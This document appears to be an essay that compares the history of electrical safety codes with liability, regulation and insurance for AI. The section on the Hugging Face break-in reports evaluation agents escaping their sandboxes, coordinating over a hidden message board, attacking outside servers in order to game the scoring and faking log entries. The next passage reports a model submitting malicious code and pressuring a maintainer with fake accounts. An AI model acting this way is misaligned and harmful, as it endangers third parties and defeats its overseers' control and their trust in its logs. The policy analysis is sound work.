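A circuit breaker, like a fuse, should cut the circuit when too much current flows. For years Federal Pacific Electric sold a line of breakers called Stab-Lok that carried UL's mark, and electricians installed them in millions of American homes. *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (Aronstein, 2024) explains that defective breakers passed certification because the company cheated on the tests, which its own staff ran on its premises while a UL inspector watched. A New Jersey court later found that this was fraud. UL said it had not known about the cheating.

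The safeguards that usually caught bad equipment then helped to spread it. Inspectors would not accept breakers without a mark, so electricians bought marked ones, and nobody tested them again after they left the factory. Owners had little chance of noticing a defect, because a defective breaker supplies power normally until there is an overload and it fails to trip. Overloads are rare. In the 43 years Aronstein spent in one house, only two breakers tripped.

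Aronstein, an engineer who has campaigned on the subject for decades, reports tests on more than 2,400 Stab-Lok breakers taken from homes. UL's standard requires breakers to trip at 135% of their rated current, but 285 of the 718 double-pole breakers, which serve large appliances such as clothes dryers, did not. The most dangerous failures, in which a breaker jammed or stayed closed at twice its rated current, numbered 59. Single-pole breakers did better, with 222 failures among 1,726. People chose to send in these breakers, so the failure rate across all homes could differ, but tests for the government around 1980 also found many failures.

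The government's investigation was inconclusive. Federal Pacific's new parent company told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1980 that many of the breakers did not meet UL's requirements, and the agency's tests confirmed this. But the agency closed the case because it could not link the failures to a hazard (CPSC 1983). The parent company argued that the breakers would trip under most overloads, and that the overloads that did not trip them were too small to heat wires dangerously. Staff did not have enough data to accept or reject this argument, and collecting it would have cost several million dollars out of an annual budget of $34 million. Aronstein later met CPSC staff to complain that people were misreading the announcement. In 2011 the agency added a note saying that it had never decided whether the breakers were safe.

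### Approved wire that aged badly

Aluminium wiring became a hazard without anyone having to break the rules. Copper was scarce in the mid-1960s, so American builders began using aluminium for ordinary household circuits, which the electrical code allowed. Aluminium carries current well enough if the wire is thicker than copper wire, but its connections to sockets and switches can slowly deteriorate, which raises their resistance. The connections then heat up whenever current flows, and the damage accumulates.

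CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011) cites a national survey of homes built before 1972. Those with aluminium wiring were 55 times as likely as those with copper to have at least one outlet connection reach "Fire Hazard Conditions", which the survey defined as sparks, charring, or cover screws hotter than 149°C. These homes did not necessarily have 55 times as many fires, since a hot or sparking connection doesn't always start one. In 1974, an overheated connection at a wall socket started a fire that killed two people in a house in Hampton Bays, New York.

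CPSC sued 26 manufacturers of aluminium wiring and asked a court to make them warn owners and repair the wiring, which it said was in as many as 1.5 to 2 million homes. Many electricians repaired the wiring by joining a short piece of copper to each aluminium wire with a cheap twist-on connector, but large numbers of these connectors overheated severely in laboratory tests. Rewiring the house with copper is the surest remedy, but many owners can't afford it.

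An inspector could have applied every rule correctly and still approved such a house when it was new, because the rules did not account for how the joints would behave after years of use. By the time people understood the problem, the wire was already inside the walls.

### Bicycle batteries and home generators

Electric bicycles brought a new fire hazard into homes much faster than aluminium wire did. A damaged or badly made cell in a lithium-ion battery can overheat, ignite the cells next to it and fill a room with fire within seconds. Many of New York City's delivery workers bought cheap batteries online and charged them in their apartments, sometimes beside the only door. Electricians don't install bicycle batteries, so inspectors don't learn about them through permits, and a battery can burn down a building even if the wiring has no faults.

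In September 2023 the city began to require certification to UL standards for the electric bicycles, scooters and batteries that businesses sold or rented there. Its fire department counted 18 deaths from lithium-ion battery fires in 2023 and 6 in 2024, but the number of fires rose from 268 to 277. If safer batteries had caused the drop in deaths, fires should have become less common too. Deaths may have fallen because people learned to charge batteries outdoors or away from exits. Luck may also have contributed, since a single fire can kill several people. The law did not stop people from using uncertified batteries they already owned, and it is hard to enforce against foreign sellers who ship batteries directly to customers.

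Home generators pose a different problem because they let a household make its own power, typically during a power cut. Carbon monoxide from generators run indoors or in garages kills dozens of Americans each year. Some newer models have a sensor that stops the engine when carbon monoxide builds up, which protects even people who ignore the instructions.

A generator plugged into a wall socket can also send current out of the house to the transformer in the street. Transformers work in both directions, so this one can raise the voltage to thousands of volts, which can kill a repair worker who thinks the line is dead. The power company can't prevent this by refusing supply, because its supply is already off.

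Small solar panels that plug into an ordinary socket, which are common in Germany, can let a wire carry more current than its breaker allows. Suppose a breaker limits a circuit to 15 amperes and a panel on the same circuit supplies another 3. Appliances can then draw 18 amperes through part of the wire while only 15 pass through the breaker. Strict limits on a panel's output keep this excess small. The panel's electronics should also shut down when the street supply fails, which protects repair workers. Since a customer can order the panel online and plug it in without telling anyone, these protections have to be built into the product.

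### Conditions for success

None of this evidence measures the separate effect of insurance premiums or insurers' inspections, although insurance is the part of the history of electrical safety that supporters of AI insurance cite most. The evidence does suggest, with varying strength, several conditions under which electrical controls work.

| Condition | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
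| Protection works without skill or attention from the user | UL's analysis of GFCIs | Well supported, while the device still works |
| Someone can refuse approval, sale or supply | Electricians bought marked breakers; registrations tripled under Part P | Well supported as a way to change what firms do; effect on deaths unmeasured |
| Complying is cheap and easy | More electrocutions where licensing was strict; deaths during amateur work | Some support, but other explanations are possible |
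| People can see losses and trace them to a cause | Federal Pacific's breakers, whose effect on fires the government could not establish | Inference from failures |
| The hazard changes slowly | Aluminium wiring and bicycle batteries, where new products outran the rules | Inference from failures |
| Owners want to avoid the harm | Owners and their families are often the victims | Inference, with clear exceptions |

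The power to refuse unmarked products can do harm as well as good, because it makes everyone depend on whoever decides what counts as safe. If a mark had not been required, some electricians might have avoided Federal Pacific's breakers, though they would have had no easy way to recognise good ones. The requirement is most useful when someone independent keeps testing products from shops and homes.

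Slow change matters because it gives people time to learn from accidents. A copper wire heats up today as it did in 1881, so a rule about its thickness remains correct, and each generation of inspectors can build on the last. This is a plausible reason for the long-term success of wiring codes, but no country offers a comparison, because the physics is equally stable everywhere. The aluminium and lithium examples show only that rules can fall behind when products change.

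It probably also helped that a fire usually damages only one building or a few, and that investigators can often find where it began. After the New England mill fires of 1881, insurers knew which installations to examine. But a fire can destroy the evidence of its cause, and a breaker that should have tripped may be too badly burned to test.

The wish to avoid harm is the least reliable condition. Most people don't want their house to burn down, which gives them a reason to hire a good electrician and buy a certified heater. But they also want the lights to stay on. Aronstein describes how some owners whose fuses kept blowing put a penny behind the fuse so that current bypassed it. This kept the power on but removed the circuit's protection against overload.

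## Who can prevent which harm

Wiring codes rely on the fact that even a careless owner who puts a penny behind a fuse doesn't want a fire. They work on people who will take a precaution if someone explains it, checks the work or charges them more for skipping it. Some harms from AI also come from carelessness, but others come from people who want to do harm or from AI agents that find ways around the limits their owners set.

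To prevent a harm, someone has to know about the danger, be able to act on it, and have a reason to. For most harms from AI, no single party meets all three conditions.

| Harm | Who knows about the danger | Who can act | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployer's careless setup | The deployer, or whoever built the system | The deployer, by narrowing permissions | Strong if the deployer bears the loss, weaker if outsiders do |
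| A defect in the model | The developer, if it looks; each deployer sees only its own failures | The developer, by repairing the model; deployers, by working around the defect | Depends on who pays for the loss |
| Misuse of a hosted model | The host, which can see the requests | The host, by filtering requests and closing accounts; the target | The host fears lawsuits and bad publicity; the user wants the harm |
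| Misuse of a privately run copy | Only the misuser, until the attack arrives | The developer, before publication; the target afterwards | Strong for the target, weak for the developer |
| An agent acting against its instructions | The developer, from training; the deployer, from logs | The developer, by training; the deployer, with limits and a shut-off | Moderate for both, weaker if the victim is a stranger |
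| Failures among many systems | Nobody sees the whole; operators of shared services see parts | Operators of shared services, and regulators | Weak, because each party bears little of the loss |

Careless setup is the harm most like bad wiring. If a clinic lets its booking agent cancel every appointment in a day, the clinic chose that setting, can change it in minutes, and will have to deal with the patients' complaints. A wiring code for AI would work best here. The clinic has less reason to be careful when the harm falls on someone else, for example if the agent tells a stranger about a patient's appointment.

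Deployers also want to avoid defects in the model, but may not recognise them. Suppose a model used by clinics sometimes swaps the day and the month in a date. Each clinic sees a few missed appointments and may blame the patients. The developer could find the error by testing for it or by receiving reports from many clinics. It could then fix the model, though clinics with downloaded copies would have to install the fix themselves.

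The assumption behind wiring codes, that users want a safer setup, does not hold at all for misuse such as fraud. If a fraudster runs a private copy of a model, nobody else knows about the fraud until it reaches a victim. The developer could have withheld the weights, but it rarely bears the losses from a stranger's fraud. The victim has the strongest motive to prevent the fraud but often has little skill or money for defence.

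An agent that acts against its instructions breaks a different assumption behind electrical codes, which is that equipment won't bypass its own fuse. The agent's owner doesn't want it to cause harm, but whoever writes the safety rules has to plan for an agent that may get around its controls.

Groups of systems can fail even when every owner is careful and every installation passes inspection. Safety engineers call it a common-mode failure when systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers look for any single failure that could cause harm and protect against it with backups or different designs. A second agent built on the same model is a poor backup because an email that fools one may well fool the other. Agents can also influence each other, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

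### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended them to work alone, without internet access. But they all installed software from one shared package store, which could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used this store to exchange messages and exploited flaws in it to get online.

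OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.) Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal OpenAI model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in a summary of the investigation.

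Many of the agents had tasks that they could not solve honestly. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

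OpenAI had trained and hosted the model and had set up and run the test, so it had most of the knowledge and means needed to prevent the harm. But the people with the knowledge could not always stop the test. A team inside the company saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident because the agents had crashed the package store. Its staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. The people leading that response did not know the board had existed. By 8 July the agents had built a new one.

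KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face also had weaknesses that only it could repair, including previously unknown flaws in how its servers handled uploaded data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company has closed the routes the agents used and found no sign that they altered any public models. It has also joined OpenAI's programme that gives trusted defenders access to more capable models, which could help it avoid another refusal like the one it met during its investigation.

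### What a deployer's code would have changed

The code sketched earlier had rules on permissions, shut-offs, outside text, logs and tests. Each of them bears on this incident.

The agents needed to do little besides install packages. A strict permissions rule would have given each agent its own set of packages, with no shared store and no route to the internet. But a rule that only required isolation might not have helped. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. An inspector who examined the design in April might well have approved it. The rule would have to require a second barrier that holds when the first fails, which OpenAI says it has now built.

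OpenAI already had a shut-off, but its staff had no clear instructions on when to use it. The company has since decided that people who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A code could require the same rule of any deployer with risky agents. It could also have required OpenAI to run new tests before the restart in July, since the company had rebuilt part of the system.

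The rule on outside text would need to cover messages from other agents. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. The message worked like an instruction hidden in an email, except that the sender was another copy of a model doing the same kind of test.

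Logs would have helped if someone had been reading them. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The agents had also learned to fake some log entries, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always in small trials. The agents edited some other logs but apparently could not change the original records behind the transcripts. A code should therefore require that a copy of the logs be kept where no agent can reach it.

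A test that OpenAI created afterwards shows most clearly how much the setup mattered. A model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both this result and the estimate about monitoring come from OpenAI, which had already studied the incident closely. METR's investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked.

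A code for deployers, the businesses that put AI into service, would still not have covered the harm that only the developer could prevent. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly tried to probe the computer system and send unauthorised messages. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour because it helped them complete tasks, and only the developer could see that happening and correct it. A code for deployers also might not cover a laboratory's internal tests unless its drafters deliberately included them, as the 1897 electrical code included power stations.

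In another test that July, the developer, Anthropic, and the deployer, the UK AI Security Institute, were separate organisations. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. If the deployer's code had required an isolated copy of the project, it would have protected the maintainer whatever the model did. Better training could also help, and newer Claude models attacked less often.

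In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California asks a court to hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was foreseeable because of how OpenAI tested its models (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). Bonta also said it was one of 80 known incidents. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, and the court has not yet ruled.

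Bonta blames OpenAI for building dangerous models, testing them without adequate controls and failing to contain them. The state does not have to separate these failures, because one company was responsible for all of them. If a hospital had downloaded a model from one company and hired another to connect it, a court would have to decide how much each company had contributed to the harm.

### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

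The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued around 1970 that the law should put the cost of an accident on the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, known as the cheapest cost avoider. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Because the principle concerns future incentives, it may assign the cost to someone who did nothing obviously wrong.

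Several studies have found that the developer is usually the party best able to prevent harm from AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites them and adds that the operator can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator does. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would instead make developers and deployers jointly liable where a system keeps changing in response to its users, because they need to solve such problems together. For open models, it would place liability first on the deployer who adapts the model for a particular purpose.

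An invented example shows why this choice matters. Suppose that 1,000 clinics use the model that swaps days and months, and that the defect gives each one a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected annual loss is $10,000 per clinic, or $10 million in total. The developer can remove the defect for $2 million, or each clinic can add its own date check for $8,000, a total of $8 million. The table shows what happens if everyone acts only on their own costs and makes no special deals.

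| Who pays for losses | Developer's expected bill if nobody acts | Each clinic's expected bill if nobody acts | Who acts | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays everything | $10 million | $0 | Developer | $2 million |
| Clinics pay everything | $0 | $10,000 | Every clinic | $8 million |
| Each side pays half | $5 million | $5,000 | Developer | $2 million |
| Developer pays at most $1,000 per clinic | $10,000 | $9,990 | Every clinic | $8 million |
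| Patients suffer the loss and cannot sue | $0 | $0 | Nobody | Nothing, but patients lose $10 million |

If the clinics have to pay for the losses, they will prevent them, but will spend $6 million more than the developer's repair would cost. The developer will make the repair once it bears more than 20% of the loss, because the repair costs $2 million and the loss is $10 million.

Sharing the loss can also leave everyone with too little reason to act. If the check cost each clinic $9,500 instead of $8,000, a clinic would install it only if the clinic bore more than 95% of the loss. If the developer bore between 5% and 20%, neither side would act, even though the developer could prevent $10 million in losses for $2 million.

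A negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it was careless, could also work here. A court that knew the figures would probably call the developer careless for leaving in place a $10 million danger that it could have removed for $2 million. But patients and clinics would have to prove what the developer could have done, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Strict liability makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless, so they wouldn't need that proof.

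### When a contract can fix the problem

Even if the law leaves the whole loss with the clinics, both they and the developer can gain from a deal. The developer could repair a hosted model and raise its price by $3,000 per clinic. It would collect an extra $3 million for a $2 million repair, and each clinic would save $5,000 compared with installing its own check.

The deal works only if the clinics know about the defect and can tell whether the developer has removed it. The developer can make its promise believable by agreeing to pay if the defect causes a loss. But if patients bear the loss, the clinics may see no reason to pay for the repair.

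Vendors' standard contracts generally offer no such promise. The Intelligence Council (2026) reports in *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Their standard terms also exclude consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost business) and give no warranty on performance. The Intelligence Council, which writes for insurance executives, concludes that the deployer bears whatever liability remains.

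Under such a cap, if a clinic pays $1,000 a year for the model and loses $1 million, the developer owes it at most $1,000. Across all 1,000 clinics, the developer expects ten losses a year and a total bill of $10,000, so liability gives it almost no reason to spend $2 million on the repair. The yearly fee would have to reach $200,000 per clinic before the capped liability covered that cost.

A cap on the developer's liability may still be reasonable. A developer can't see every use of its model, and without a cap it might have to charge a clinic that uses the model to book appointments as much as a company that uses it to run a factory. Large customers may also negotiate better terms. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised to protect customers against copyright claims, which shows that vendors will accept a particular risk to win business. But a clinic that pays $1,000 a year has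 little chance of negotiating alone.

### No contract for free weights

A developer that gives its weights away has no price it can raise, and it often does not know who is using the model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which provides material "as is" and disclaims liability for it. A clinic that downloads the model has a licence to use it but has not paid the developer to repair anything.

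The clinics could try to share the $2 million cost of a repair. If more than 250 of them split it equally, each would pay less than the $8,000 its own check would cost. But once someone publishes a repaired model, every clinic can use it, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. If they all wait, each will spend $8,000 on its own check.

Open weights offer one solution, because someone other than the developer can repair the model. A company that sells finished booking agents to several hundred clinics could pay for the repair and recover the cost through its prices. The repair might cost this company more than it would the developer, which has the training data and knows how it built the model. But the clinics would have a company to contract with, and that company would have a reason to look for defects before they caused losses.

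A law could instead make the original developer liable. The developer might repair the model, or it might stop publishing weights, since it earns nothing from the clinics to cover the extra cost. The law may not affect a developer in another country at all. Making deployers liable is easier to enforce and would still get the defect fixed in this example, though at the higher cost of $8 million. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes letting developers escape liability only if they have disclosed enough about what went into the system. That disclosure would at least help deployers find such defects.

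### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Governments can also require a minimum level of safety before any loss occurs. Such a rule can change the behaviour of companies it doesn't cover. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on large suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. The article's author and two colleagues had worked out the argument mathematically in a paper since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

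In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) imagine a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it for customers. The developer first brings the product to safety level *x*, and the deployer then raises it to *y*. In the simplest version, the developer's cost is *x*² and the deployer's is (*y* − *x*)², so each improvement a company makes costs it more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product. The revenue equals *y*, and the companies agree in advance how to divide it.

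If the companies divide the revenue equally, each receives half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds. Each stops after adding 0.25, because any more would cost more than it earned. The final level of safety is 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, just below its current level of 0.50. The deployer must then reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing, so the developer's first 0.24 of effort would make the final product no safer and earn the developer no extra revenue. The developer therefore stops investing and takes half of the 0.49 in revenue, for a profit of 0.245. The deployer does all the work at a cost of 0.2401, which leaves it a profit of 0.0049. The product's safety falls to 0.49, and the total cost of making it safe almost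 doubles.

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but it can be larger if the developer takes more of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of the revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule on the deployer will reduce safety. In one of their numerical examples, with three deployers in different markets, a rule on the deployers alone made two of the three products less safe. But the effect occurs only when the rule requires less safety than the companies would have achieved without it, so in the simple version a requirement of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety.

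Regulating both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could agree to this without a law, but once the developer had spent its money, the deployer would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. The law gives each company confidence that the other will do its part.

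The model's assumptions limit how far these results apply to real laws. It treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, and assumes that both obey the rules perfectly. In practice, a developer can't choose how many appointments a clinic's agent may cancel, and a clinic can't retrain the AI, so a rule on one company replaces only some of the other's safety work. The simple version of the model also assumes that customers reward safety, which is less likely when the people harmed are strangers to them. According to the Fast Company article, the model does not measure the effects of any existing law.

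The result changes again when the weights are free. In the model, a developer that receives none of the revenue spends nothing on safety, so a rule on deployers can't make it spend less. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest for hosted AI models, where the developer and the deployer both earn money from the product. A code for deployers of hosted models should set a higher standard than careful companies already meet, and the law should put duties on the developers as well.

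### Proposals to make developers pay

A liability cap in a vendor's contract generally binds only the customers who agreed to it. Third parties who are harmed can still sue, but they may struggle to prove that the developer was careless. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

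The draft SAFE AI Act goes further and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face quite well, since nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to break into another company. It would not help a clinic that lost its own money because of a defect, and it would probably not cover harm by a criminal who used a model exactly as intended. The sponsors also want civil penalties for companies that break the act's rules. They were still asking for advice on the text when Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced it in November.

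Much would depend on what counts as an unintended action. Suppose a shop gives an agent far more access than it needs, and the agent deletes a supplier's records by mistake. The shop could have prevented this by changing one setting, while the developer may never have known the shop existed. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the shop would have little reason to be careful. The law could avoid this by letting the developer recover some of the money from a careless deployer.

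Colorado's new AI law applies relative fault in discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains. A court decides how much the developer and the deployer each contributed to the harm. This suits cases in which a biased model and a careless employer both played a part. But it requires evidence about both companies, and neither can predict its share of the fault with much confidence when it decides how much to spend on precautions.

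For the worst accidents, Trout prefers a simpler rule. He argues that developers should have strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophes that harm people outside the market for the product. Strict liability means victims need not prove carelessness, limited liability caps what the developer owes, and exclusive liability means victims can claim only from the developer, even if a deployer also made mistakes. Exclusive liability would give deployers less reason to be careful, so it makes most sense for disasters they can do little to prevent.

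None of these rules would deter a criminal who has downloaded a model. A developer that expected to pay for crimes committed with its model might test the model more thoroughly or keep the weights private, but only if a court could make it pay. If a criminal uses a foreign open-weight model to attack a hospital, the hospital may have nobody it can realistically sue and will have to rely on its own defences.

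## Whether AI losses can be insured

A hospital with nobody to sue may still be able to claim on its own insurance. Insurance could also pay when a shop's AI agent gives away money. But insurers cover only losses they can price and survive, and many doubt that AI losses qualify.

### What an insurer needs

An insurer collects a premium from each of many customers and pays the few who suffer losses. To set the premium, it needs data on past losses. It also needs most losses to be independent, so that a loss at one customer doesn't make a loss at another more likely and the yearly total stays near the average. The insurer has to be able to survive the worst year, and it has to know something about how its customers behave.

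An insurer without that knowledge faces two problems. One is moral hazard, because an online shop might drop its daily refund limit once it is insured. The other is adverse selection, meaning the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. In the earlier example, shops with a refund limit expected to lose $5,000 a year, and shops without one expected to lose $20,000. If half of all shops have the limit and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone at least the average, $12,500. The careful shops may decide that this is too much for a $5,000 risk and leave, in which case the insurer must charge the remaining shops $20,000.

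In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, rated generative AI on nine criteria for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner had published in 1982. AI failed three of the criteria, had significant problems with five and passed one. The failures included the size of the largest possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI. Gregory Allen discusses these ratings in his September 2026 paper for CSIS.

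Insurers also have little data on AI losses so far. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, described claims to date as very limited. Allen points out that AI losses have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false promise cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and concludes that any premium is a guess. But the settlement concerned pirated books, which is a different kind of loss from a chatbot's mistake. Insurers might find each kind more predictable if they priced the two separately.

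### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It should expect 100 losses, or $100 million in claims. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of total claims (roughly how much the total differs from the average in a typical year) is $1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $10 million. A premium of $13,000 per deployer would bring in $130 million, enough to cover the claims in almost every year.

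Now suppose that all 10,000 deployers use the same model, and that their losses come only from a flaw in it that has a 1% chance of affecting them all at once. Each deployer's risk and the expected total loss are the same as before, but the insurer now pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The table adds two cases between these extremes.

| Source of the losses | Expected yearly claims | Standard deviation | A bad year |
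|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | $100 million | $10 million | More than about $124 million, one year in 100 |
| One model that everyone uses | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion, one year in 100 |
| Ten models with 1,000 users each and unrelated flaws | $100 million | $315 million | $1 billion or more, about one year in 10 |
| Independent accidents (0.9% a year each) plus a flaw shared by all (0.1%) | $100 million | $316 million | About $10 billion, one year in 1,000 |

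In the last case only a tenth of the expected loss comes from the shared flaw, but the standard deviation is still more than 30 times as large as with independent accidents alone. A limit of $1 million on each policy doesn't help, because the insurer could still have to pay all the policies at once.

An insurer could cover the single shared model if it had $10 billion available. If investors wanted 5% a year for putting that money at risk, it would cost $500 million a year, or $50,000 per deployer, on top of the $10,000 in expected claims. Correlation therefore makes insurance unaffordable for many customers even when an insurer could cover the loss. With a 1% yearly risk, there is also a 90% chance of no claims in the first ten years, so an insurer that overlooks the correlation might conclude that its premiums were more than high enough.

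According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one developer's mistake.

### Fires that spread between buildings

Fire insurers once had the same problem, because a fire could spread through a whole city. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of insurers, and many policyholders received only part of what they were owed. Insurers learned to limit how much property they covered on any one block, using street maps that marked each building's materials. They spread their business across many cities and bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. They also pressed cities to improve their water supplies and fire brigades.

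An AI insurer could likewise limit how many of its customers rely on one model. It would need a record of which model and version each customer runs. But clinics in Ohio and Portugal can run the same flawed model, so a reinsurer that spreads its business around the world may still face all the claims at once.

The spread of open-weight models could make AI losses easier or harder to insure. If deployers chose among many unrelated models, insurers would be closer to the ten-model case in the table. But many adapted models are built from the same few downloaded models and may have inherited the same flaws. One bad update to a hosted model can break thousands of customers' systems at once, while an unrepaired flaw in downloaded copies may cause claims for years.

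### Exclusions and sublimits

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. An insurer that covered damage from a customer's mistakes generally had to pay whether a person or a model had made them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". According to CSIS, AIUC and its co-authors estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind.

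Insurers are now trying to limit that exposure. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, offered American insurers three optional exclusions for general liability policies, the basic cover against lawsuits over injury and damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes all three. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel, arising from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and another excludes harm from finished products and completed work. ISO's forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, so the wording could spread quickly.

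Suppose a shop's AI agent gives a customer the wrong instructions for connecting a washing machine, and the kitchen floods. Under the broadest exclusion, the shop's insurer could refuse to pay. The insurer might also refuse when AI played only a small part. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. However, the law firm Jones Day advises policyholders in *"A-Eye" on Coverage* that, under established principles, exclusions must be clearly worded and read narrowly. Courts have yet to settle how those principles apply to these exclusions.

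Some insurers have sought wider exclusions of their own. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose cover over a false accusation that it used AI. WR Berkley also has an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The exclusion's definition of AI, as quoted by Jones Day, seems broad enough to include a spam filter. AIG said it wanted only the option of an exclusion and had no plans to use it.

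That difference between permission and use makes it hard to say how common AI exclusions are. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 regulatory filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia, 2,369 of them in force by the end of July. Rosanes (2026) reports this count under the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (CGL stands for commercial general liability), but these are filings, not policies, and one insurer can file in dozens of states. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings on generative AI early in the year, and that insurers often file a form just to have it ready. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the exclusions but didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting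 them.

Regulators have rarely rejected the requests. Allen cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of them. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most. Big "I" gives an approval rate of just over 41% but a rejection rate below 1%, so many of the requests it counted were probably still pending.

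Cyber policies, which cover hacking and data breaches, have changed less. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes them as the most stable source of AI cover for now, and some insurers have confirmed that they will pay for deepfake fraud. But some cyber policies contain sublimits, which are lower caps on particular kinds of loss. A policy might pay up to $5 million for an ordinary breach but only $250,000 if AI was involved. A customer with a $1 million AI loss would then bear three-quarters of it. Definitions can also leave gaps. If a policy covers the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue AI agent does.

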